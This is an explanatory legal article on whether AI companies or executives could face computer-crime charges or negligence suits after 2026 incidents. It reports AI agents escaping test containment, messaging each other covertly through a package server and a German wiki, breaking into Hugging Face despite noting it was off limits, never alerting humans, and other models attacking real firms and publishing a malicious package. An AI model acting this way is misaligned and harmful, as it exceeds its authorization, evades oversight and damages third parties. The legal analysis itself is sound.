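# Prosecuting AI executives or AI companies for computer intrusions and negligence under existing law

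## What happened in 2026, and why is it hard to say who is responsible?

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build large AI models, disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers without any employee ordering it. AI agents are models that pursue a task by taking actions on computers with little human direction. American law already covers break-ins committed by people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking statute, makes them a crime and lets some victims sue, and negligence law makes people pay for certain harms they cause through carelessness. Whether the developer (the company that builds, trains or tests a system), its executives, or both can be held responsible under either law depends on who made which decisions and what they knew at the time. Almost all the public information about this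 comes from the companies that would be the defendants.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents entered its systems while taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to break in through that flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI gave the test to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, and to a research model that it never meant to release and had trained for persistence and teamwork among agents.

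People at OpenAI chose the test conditions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, says the company wanted to measure the most that the models could do, so it ran them without the filters that keep its commercial products from helping with dangerous hacking. OpenAI also had software that monitored models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in much of its other work, but it did not run on these tests. In a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company had improved those monitors since the incident, with the incident in mind, so the estimate probably overstates what the July version would have caught.

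OpenAI tried to contain the tests by giving the agents no direct internet connection. The agents could reach an internal server that fetched software packages for them, and they got out by exploiting flaws in it that its maker did not yet know about. The test itself made an escape more likely. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another were among these.

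The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts with the help of AI tools. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the package server, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

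The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected keys to the company's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. Hugging Face's own reconstruction covers about 17,600 separate actions, and the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted it at length (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The company found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test, and found no access to other customer content.

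The incident had other victims besides Hugging Face. The agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running, and worked partly from there. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that during the incident the models had used credentials exposed on the internet to enter four accounts on four other services.

Published accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted, but the best figure is roughly two and a half days. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) gives six days. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 9 to 13 July, but that includes the time the agents spent on the outside machine from which they launched the attack. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face itself to 11–13 July, and Wijk and colleagues have the attack starting early on the 11th and winding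 down over the next two days. The first confirmed leak of internal data came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and the last action that Hugging Face recovered came a little under two and a half days later, at 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face's own *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* also gives "roughly two and a half days".

The instructions matter more to a prosecutor than the duration. Wijk and colleagues found that the task instructions required each agent to use only the specified flaw and counted any other route as a failure. The agents often noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them still joined in. The reason they gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the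 test was marked. They already had the flags but expected a marker to reject any obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. A handful of agents mentioned alerting a human in their transcripts, but none of them tried. The public record therefore contains nothing that looks like a decision to attack Hugging Face except text that software produced.

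### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

Agents were using strangers' Hugging Face accounts about two months before the July attack. On 13 May, during a training run, one agent looked for a missing file using an access key that a Hugging Face user had left exposed. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed keys and used them to create pages on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity led to the July intrusion. But around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to.

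On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents probing OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, but nobody discovered this until 5 July, when a second team investigated the server's collapse under the agents' traffic on 4 July. That team took the server offline, and OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the vulnerability it knew about and told the manufacturer. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

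Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face detected it and shut the agents out. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system of unknown origin and said the company had informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still running, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. An alarm about that intrusion led OpenAI staff to discover that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, compared findings with Hugging Face and told it what had happened. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

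OpenAI published a technical report and a summary in August. The report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says "should have". The second wording would be much more useful to a claimant, because negligence depends on what a company should have done. OpenAI also writes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 July, though its own responders had identified the board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the finding never reached those leaders, or if it did and nobody understood what it meant. The documents do not say which happened, and they name no one, referring instead to "an internal team", "on-call response staff" and "leaders".

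The outside investigation cannot fill that gap because OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the May sightings, the adequacy of the safeguards and the company's handling of the alarms. OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, although Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they flag it. Their account is good evidence of what the agents did, but the evidence of what any manager knew is still inside the company. CyberScoop reported that at least one state attorney general has issued a subpoena for more information.

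### Anthropic's three cases, and some later ones

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were working in, or with, environments supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. In each exercise, the model was told to break into a fictional target and was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have internet access.

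In four runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, its reasoning eventually identified the target as real, but that never led it to stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model, for internal research only, scanned some 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped without being told to after concluding that the company was real.

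The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, halted all its hacking tests that day, and sent notice to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the incidents.

People played a different part in Anthropic's incidents than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's agents got round a technical barrier and ignored a rule. Anthropic's agents had an instruction to attack, no stated limit on where to look, and false information from the people in charge about what was real. Anthropic describes the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software and set-up around a model). That is mostly fair as a defence of the models, though the company itself faults how far Mythos 5 went. It is riskier as a legal position, because an operational failure is a failure by people, which someone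 suing for negligence has to prove.

More cases surfaced in September. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had been writing messages to one another on a German programming wiki since May, although their set-up was supposed to let them only read the web. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept quiet about it for weeks. If the wiki let any visitor write, this is a weak example of breaking in. A prosecutor's stronger point is that the agents kept posting after the administrator had begun to delete their pages. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had identified a dozen more websites where agents that the researchers themselves attributed to OpenAI, as "seemingly built by OpenAI", had taken unauthorised actions.

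Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found similar conduct when it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, including an agent that made up online identities to get into secure systems (Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*). Government staff ran the agents in those tests, and the developers had only built the models.

### Crimes, civil claims and states of mind

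In early August, Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the CFAA. Answering that question requires distinguishing between several things that people call "responsibility" in everyday speech.

A crime is a wrong against the public. A government prosecutor decides whether to bring the case, and a conviction can lead to a fine or, for an individual, prison. A civil claim belongs to whoever suffered the harm, who can sue for money or a court order. One event can give rise to both, and neither depends on the other. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in the same statement in which OpenAI admitted the intrusion. That may bear on whether Hugging Face sues, but it does not affect a prosecutor's power to bring charges.

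Criminal and civil cases also require different amounts of proof. A prosecutor must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant usually must show only that the claim is more likely true than not, which lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose the evidence made it 70 per cent likely that the staff on call on 27 June understood that the agents might get out. A civil jury could find that they understood this, but a criminal jury would have to acquit if a conviction depended on it.

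Most serious crimes also require a particular state of mind, the mental element (*mens rea* in lawyers' Latin). The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on, sorts these states into four. Take someone burning rubbish beside a neighbour's fence:

- **Purpose:** he lights the fire in order to burn the fence down.
- **Knowledge:** he only wants to be rid of the rubbish, but he has piled it against the fence and is practically certain that the fence will burn too.
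- **Recklessness:** he sees the wind carrying sparks towards the fence, understands the danger, and goes indoors for lunch anyway.
- **Negligence:** he never thinks about the wind, though any careful person would have.

The last two differ in whether he noticed the risk. Criminal law seldom punishes negligence, and when it does, it normally requires a gross lapse. Civil courts routinely award damages for ordinary carelessness. Federal statutes do not follow the Code word for word, but most CFAA offences require intent or knowledge, which are at the upper end of the scale. The public evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff bears mainly on recklessness and negligence: somebody judged an alarm not serious enough to stop a test, and nobody checked a network connection.

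In law a company is a person, separate from the people who own it and run it. It can own property, sue, be sued and be convicted of a crime, though it cannot go to prison. A company acts and thinks only through people, so courts need rules for deciding which employees' acts and thoughts count as the company's. Its officers are separate persons too, so a verdict against OpenAI would not convict its chief executive, Sam Altman. A case against him would need evidence about him personally. The August documents contain no such evidence. They mention reports to "executive leadership" only after the company had grasped the scale of the problem.

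An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can charge or sue it. That leaves three separate questions about the people and companies involved.

One difficulty is identifying who acted. Software sent the commands to Hugging Face's servers, and a court would have to decide whether they count as the conduct of the company that launched the agents, of the employee who started the run, or of no one. The question is harder in the Anthropic cases because one company ran the models and another supplied the environment.

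It is also hard to say who had the required state of mind. The transcripts contain passages that would be damning if a human hacker had written them, but under the law a person must have had that state of mind, and those involved knew different parts of what was happening at different times.

The remaining question is whether the company, a manager who could have stopped the tests, an outside partner, or some combination of them can be charged or sued. The answer can differ between criminal charges and civil suits. A court might treat the agents' entry into Hugging Face as OpenAI's own act and still find that nobody at OpenAI intended it. A charge of intentional hacking would then fail, but a negligence suit over the same events could go ahead.

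## What does the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbid?

The CFAA forbids seven kinds of conduct, and a developer's liability depends largely on whether it acted "knowingly", "intentionally" or "recklessly". Congress passed the first version in 1984 and substantially amended it in 1986. Later amendments widened both the conduct that the Act forbids and the range of computers that it protects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023).

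Four of the seven kinds of offence have little to do with the 2026 intrusions, because they concern national secrets, US government computers, trafficking in passwords and extortion. The other three include the five offences in the table below, which follows the official text, govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, and gives the maximum prison term for a first conviction.

| Offence | Act | Mental element for the access | Mental element for the damage | Maximum prison term |
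|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Entering a computer without authorization, or going beyond the access one has, and obtaining information from a protected computer | Intent | None; no damage necessary | 1 year; 5 years if done for commercial advantage or private gain, or to further another crime or civil wrong, or if the information is worth more than $5,000 |
| (a)(4) | Entering a protected computer in the same ways, to further a fraud and obtain something of value | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | None; no damage necessary | 5 years |
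| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a protected computer | No access necessary, but the sending must be knowing | Intent | 10 years if it causes one of six listed harms, otherwise 1 year; longer for recklessly causing serious injury or death |
| (a)(5)(B) | Entering a protected computer without authorization and damaging it | Intent | Recklessness | 5 years if it causes one of the six harms, otherwise 1 year |
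| (a)(5)(C) | Entering a protected computer without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intent | None | 1 year |

Repeat offenders face up to ten or twenty years in prison. The Act also punishes attempts and conspiracies. Any offence can also lead to a fine, and a convicted defendant must forfeit any personal property used to commit the crime. Read literally, that could include the servers that ran a developer's agents, and a prosecutor might argue that it includes the model too.

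Of the five offences, (a)(2)(C) is the closest match for what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because they downloaded private code and the offence requires no damage. It is normally a misdemeanour, but if the code was worth over $5,000 or the purpose was commercial advantage, it becomes a felony, a crime with a possible sentence of more than a year. Subsection (a)(4) fits poorly because nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended fraud.

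### Recklessness covers only the damage

Subsection (a)(5)(B) requires the defendant to have entered the computer intentionally. The word "recklessly", which has drawn attention to the subsection, applies only to the damage.

Suppose a student guesses a hospital administrator's password so she can look around, then runs a program that she knows might crash the appointments system, and it does. She is guilty under (a)(5)(B) because she entered intentionally and caused the damage recklessly. Suppose instead that she writes a program to explore her own network and runs it despite suspecting that it may stray into the hospital's. It does, and crashes the same system. She was reckless throughout, but she never meant to enter the hospital's computers, so on its ordinary reading the offence does not cover her.

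The developers' position is closer to the second case. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a company could face charges under (a)(5)(B) if it disabled a model's safeguards, gave it a hacking task and left it some route to outside networks. Those facts are good evidence of recklessness about what the agents might do, but they do not show that anyone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. The precedents it cites, a carmaker's remote software update and the self-spreading program that Robert Morris released in 1988, do not resolve this problem, because both defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines and misjudged the damage.

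Subsection (a)(5)(C) requires no particular state of mind about the damage, but the entry must again be intentional. Subsection (a)(5)(A) does not require entry, but it does require intent to cause damage. That offence best describes the malicious package that Anthropic's Mythos 5 published, though a prosecutor would need a defendant who intended to damage the systems the package ran on. Nobody can commit any of the five offences through recklessness or negligence alone.

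### Protected computers, damage and loss

The term "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read (a)(2)(C) to cover, at a minimum, information on every computer that connects to the internet. Hugging Face's servers therefore qualify. The definition also includes machines abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication, so the Act can cover a server in Germany.

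"Damage" covers anything that corrupts data, software or a system, or makes it less available. Deleting a file or crashing a server is damage. Copying a file normally leaves it unchanged, so data theft is hard to prosecute as damage. A prosecutor trying to prove damage at Hugging Face would therefore have a stronger argument based on the commands the agents ran on its production servers and the control they gained over a cluster than on the downloaded code. Those commands and that control arguably impaired the integrity of the systems.

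"Loss" is easier to prove. It means any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring the system, and any revenue lost because service was interrupted. The cost of Hugging Face's work to reconstruct the attack should count. An organisation that didn't notice an intrusion can still incur a loss if it later learns of the break-in and pays someone to check its systems. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusions.

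The amount of the loss can decide whether (a)(5)(A) and (a)(5)(B) are felonies, because the longer sentences apply only where the offence causes one of six harms:

- at least $5,000 of loss within a year, added up across all victims
- actual or potential interference with someone's medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage to a computer used by or for the US government in the administration of justice, national defence or national security
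- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year

The cost of an investigation like Hugging Face's would quickly exceed $5,000. If running commands on 41 servers counts as damaging them, a prosecutor could rely on the last item and would not need to prove any financial loss.

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court remarked that the Act's definitions of "damage" and "loss" concern technological harms, such as corrupted files. Lower courts disagree about how far this narrows "loss". The cost of cleaning up after outsiders break in should count as loss on either view.

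### Gates that are up or down

Apart from (a)(5)(A), each offence in the table can rest on access "without authorization", which the Act does not define. *Van Buren* is the leading case on its meaning. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000 from an acquaintance. He used his own valid login, but his department banned searches for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under (a)(2), and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction six to three.

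The case concerned the Act's other phrase, "exceeds authorized access", which means using permitted access to obtain information that one "is not entitled so to obtain". Government lawyers argued that "so" covered any clearly stated limit on the circumstances in which someone may obtain the information, including the department's ban on personal searches. The Court held that "so" refers only to the method already mentioned, using a computer that one is allowed to use. An employee therefore breaks this law if he gets into Folder X, which is closed to him, but not if he opens Folder Y, which he has access to, for a bad reason.

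Justice Barrett's opinion applied the same "gates-up-or-down inquiry" to both phrases, under which a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a part of it. An outsider with no permission at all accesses a system without authorization, and an insider who enters a closed area exceeds authorized access. The Court added that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer.

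Kerr, a law professor and former computer crime prosecutor, argues in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that the decision settles that the CFAA is fundamentally a law against trespass. In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access or whether contracts and policies do too. *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls this omission unfortunate. Kerr favours a test based on authentication, such as a password check. Ohm, in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, expects courts to disregard terms buried in small print but would let an owner bar a particular user by letter.

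Lower courts have divided on this. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, held that copying data from a public website was probably lawful under the CFAA even after the owner had sent such a letter, because public pages have no access restrictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that a federal judge in Utah read the law more broadly and allowed a claim against someone who had reached sensitive pages without passwords by guessing their addresses. The case against a company is stronger when it also evades technical blocks, as a trial judge found in Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent (discussed in the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*).

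The outcome of that debate does not matter for the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents broke into internal production servers where no outsider had permission to be. Using login details that other people had left exposed does not help the defence either, since Ohm treats entry with a stolen password as the textbook case of access without authorization. The German programming wiki is a much harder case, because it may have had no gate.

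### When federal prosecutors will bring a charge

The Department of Justice's charging policy, *9-48.000*, a chapter of its Justice Manual updated in May 2022, also restricts federal prosecutors. They may charge someone with access without authorization only if nobody entitled to give permission had given it under any circumstances, the defendant "knew of the facts that made the defendant's access without authorization", and the prosecution would serve the department's aims of protecting privacy and cybersecurity.

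The policy lists ways to prove that knowledge. The computer's owner may have installed technology meant to keep people out, even if it failed. Someone may have told the defendant plainly to stay away. The defendant's own words or behaviour may also show that he knew. If a human hacker had written the agents' notes about Hugging Face being out of bounds, a prosecutor would have little left to prove about his knowledge. But employees who did not know that their agents were inside Hugging Face did not know the facts that made the access unauthorized. Deleting unwanted pages, as happened on the German wiki, probably falls short of the express withdrawal of permission that the policy describes. The policy's example is an unambiguous written demand that the defendant receives and understands.

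Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, said he would not look to a CFAA charge for these intrusions under the present statute, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, disagreed, arguing that after several incidents developers can no longer say they did not know what their agents could do. That seems right, but it is a better argument for recklessness, because a developer can know that agents sometimes escape without knowing, during a particular test, that they have entered a particular company's servers.

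If prosecutors could prove knowledge, other parts of the policy would favour prosecution. It directs them to consider how sensitive the affected system was and whether a new technique or area of crime makes deterrence more important.

The Department of Justice has instructed prosecutors to decline a case if the defendant intended to do good-faith security research and did so. It announced this as its first such instruction. Research qualifies only if the access is solely for testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw, the work is designed to avoid harm, and the results are used mainly to make that class of machine or service, or its users, safer.

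A developer would struggle to bring the Hugging Face break-in under this exception. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored. Nobody was looking for flaws in Hugging Face in order to fix them. A company also can't easily claim that it entered Hugging Face to do research if it says it never meant to enter.

The policy is internal guidance, so defendants cannot enforce it in court and the department can rewrite it. But withdrawing it would not necessarily remove the knowledge requirement, because the department presents that requirement as part of proving that a defendant acted "knowingly or intentionally", words that appear in the statute.

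### Suing under the Act

Subsection (g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or a court order. The case must involve one of the first five harms in the list above, so damage to ten computers is not enough by itself. A claimant who relies on the $5,000 loss alone can recover only economic damages. The claimant must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, so Hugging Face has until at least July 2028.

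A civil claimant must still prove a violation, with the same mental element as in a prosecution. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims might sue under subsection (g) on theories of "recklessness or foreseeability". Neither theory would be enough without intentional access or, under (a)(5)(A), intentional damage.

The last sentence of subsection (g) bars any action under it "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Citizendium's *PATRIOT Act Section 816* traces this bar to the 2001 PATRIOT Act and describes it as a safe harbour for manufacturers. Software customers had been bringing such suits. Hall Approved's *In Re America Online, Inc. Version 5.0 Software Litigation* reproduces one in which people who had installed an AOL program combined a CFAA claim with claims for defective design and negligence.

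In *In re iPhone Application Litigation* (2011), users alleged that Apple had designed its phones so that other companies' apps could collect users' personal data, and had taken "no meaningful steps" to stop them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case because the users had not shown a concrete injury, but added that the CFAA bars claims for negligent software design. If a customer's AI agent entered a company's systems and the company sued the developer for building the agent carelessly, it would meet the same objection.

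The bar does not cover intentional damage. When iPhone owners sued Apple over updates that allegedly slowed their phones, the court let them proceed under (a)(5)(A) because they alleged that Apple knowingly sent the code and intended the damage. Their separate claim of unauthorized access failed because they had chosen to install the updates, as the Michigan Technology Law Review's *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point* (2019) explains. A later ruling, summarised in Midpage's *In re Apple Inc*, left both outcomes in place.

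The bar in the last sentence of subsection (g) also mentions only design and manufacture. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the agents themselves, and a claimant could argue that they operated them carelessly by leaving an internet connection open or resuming a test after an alarm. That argument might avoid the bar, but the claim would still fail for lack of an intentional violation. A more useful limit for claimants is that the bar applies only to claims "under this subsection", so it doesn't affect negligence claims under state law.

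### State computer crime laws

All fifty states have their own computer misuse laws. California's matters most here because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code forbids various kinds of access and interference "without permission", and victims can also sue under it. In the iPhone apps case, the federal court noted earlier rulings in its district that a person acts without permission only by overcoming a technical or code-based barrier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's internal servers overcame such a barrier.

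Section 502 also covers anyone who knowingly introduces a "computer contaminant," such as a virus or worm, into a computer or network. Mythos 5's malicious package may fit that description, but prosecutors would again have to show that a person knowingly introduced it.

The state and federal laws can lead to different results on the same facts. In *Margolis v. Apple Inc* (2025), a dispute over another iPhone update, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the CFAA claim but allowed the section 502 claim to proceed (FindLaw, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). State prosecutors also do not have to follow the Justice Department's charging policy.

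## When an AI agent breaks in, who has "accessed" the computer?

Nearly every computer crime a developer might face requires the defendant to have "accessed" a computer. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) pointed out in July that a person who knowingly used an undiscovered flaw to get into another organisation's systems would be committing a crime. But in the 2026 intrusions, software sent the commands, so a court would have to decide who accessed the computers before considering what anyone intended.

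### Amazon's case against a shopping agent

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Smith (2026), writing for a three-judge panel, described the facts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*. Perplexity, an AI company, had released Comet, a web browser that runs on the customer's own computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant. If a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the customer's browser exchanges data with Amazon.

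Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and it repeated this afterwards. Browsers usually send each website a short label that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have revealed the agent and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under (a)(2) of the CFAA and section 502, California's hacking law.

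On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case is pending. She thought the question was close but found "strong evidence" that Perplexity was entering password-protected accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the order relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision in which the Ninth Circuit held that users' consent was not enough to authorize access once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay away.

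The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. Following *Van Buren*, it defined access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity's servers had never entered Amazon's, because only the customer's browser communicated with Amazon's servers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which covers people and companies, but the panel held that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The customer was the person using that tool to enter Amazon's site. Perplexity did not enter it merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

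The panel supported this reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case like Amazon's, because the same words define the crime. The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking in, any customer who asked the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping it, and they doubted that Congress would have wanted that.

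Section 502 is broader, since it also covers a person who "causes" a computer to be accessed. Amazon lost on that claim too, because the panel thought the customer was still the person responsible for the access.

The panel ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might, on other facts, "exercise control over the Assistant in such a way as to gain entry". It also did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization, whether Amazon had suffered the necessary loss, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the branch of civil law that includes negligence. The case was continuing in the trial court in September, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

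### Is the design of the software the right test?

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the decision as a better precedent than the one it replaced. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and runs the blog that published the piece, was less satisfied. In comments below it, Goldman warned that a software provider becomes the legally responsible actor if it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line", and predicted inconsistent rulings and expensive defences. Goldman compared the case with Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up seats. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG relayed their requests through its own internet addresses. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster perhaps should have sued the brokers instead.

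Wu objects in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* that the panel's test depends on where the software runs. Agents are moving off customers' machines and onto their providers' servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer. Two agents could buy the same kettle for the same customer, one running on the customer's machine and the other on its provider's server, and only the second agent's provider would have "accessed" Amazon. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent carries out a customer's request would normally share the customer's permission, but would lose it by using the session for its own purposes.

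Kerr, the former computer crime prosecutor, took a similar view before the ruling. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) starts with password sharing and argues that someone who borrows an account holder's password is authorized if and only if they are acting as that person's agent. Kerr once gave an assistant the password to an email account so that she could collect students' assignments, and her access legally counted as his. But a man who bought a LendingTree customer's password from one of the customer's employees, and used it to enrich himself, was in the same position as a thief. Kerr also doubted that every login is a "gate" in the *Van Buren* sense, because many shops use accounts mainly to keep track of their customers.

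The ruling neither accepts nor rejects Kerr's test, because he was writing about authorization, which the panel did not address. Wu's criticism of the panel seems right for commercial products, since an engineering choice that the customer never notices is a poor basis for deciding who committed a federal crime. The criticism matters less for the intrusions of July 2026, because both tests point to the developer as the one who accessed the computers.

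### When the developer is also the user

OpenAI's hacking tests had no outside customer. OpenAI chose the tasks, launched the agents and ran them on its own machines. If the user of an agent is the one who accesses a computer, OpenAI is the obvious candidate here. The agents were also working for OpenAI, and the company could not rely on a customer's permission, because nobody involved had any right to be inside Hugging Face's systems.

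Law firms advising developers have reached a similar conclusion. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court may rule differently if an agent contacts another company's servers without a user in between. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that more control by the developer could change the outcome. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit.

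A human hacker who attacks through a hijacked computer has still accessed the target, and the hijacked computer's owner is another victim. OpenAI would therefore have a weak argument if it said that its own servers were not in direct contact with Hugging Face because its agents launched much of the attack from an outside machine. Amazon's shoppers were different from the owner of a hijacked computer because they had accounts and had asked the Assistant to visit the store.

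Anthropic might have a stronger argument based on the system's design. If the attacks came from the machines of Irregular, its testing partner, and Anthropic's servers only ran the models, the arrangement would resemble Perplexity's, and Anthropic could say that Irregular was the party in contact with the victims. But a shopper uses the Assistant for their own purposes, while Irregular used the models in tests for Anthropic's benefit. Anthropic itself calls the tests its evaluations.

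Under the ruling, when Britain's AI Security Institute ran the agents, the institute would be more likely than the companies that built the models to count as having accessed the computers. The same goes for a paying customer whose agent strays into someone else's network. On this reasoning, a developer's legal risk is highest while it is testing an agent and lower after it sells the agent.

An important difference is that Amazon's shoppers told the Assistant to go to Amazon, whereas nobody told OpenAI's agents to go to Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit did not say whether a person who sends an agent to one computer has "accessed" a different one that the agent enters on its own. To prove access in that situation, a prosecutor would have to rely on older rules about crimes that people commit through something or somebody else.

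### Committing a crime through a tool or an innocent helper

The simplest of these rules treats software as an instrument. Every hacker works through a machine, and courts treat what the machine does as the hacker's act, even if the hacker does not control each step. Cohen and colleagues note that an appeals court upheld Robert Morris's conviction although he gave his program no further direction once it was spreading. The Ninth Circuit's description of the Assistant as a tool helps prosecutors here, because a tool's actions are ordinarily attributed to its user.

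The criminal law textbook chapter *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability* gives an example from long before AI, in which a man trains his dog to fetch his neighbour's newspaper every morning and keeps the paper. The man is the thief, and the dog is an "innocent instrumentality", no more to blame in law than a gun used in a murder.

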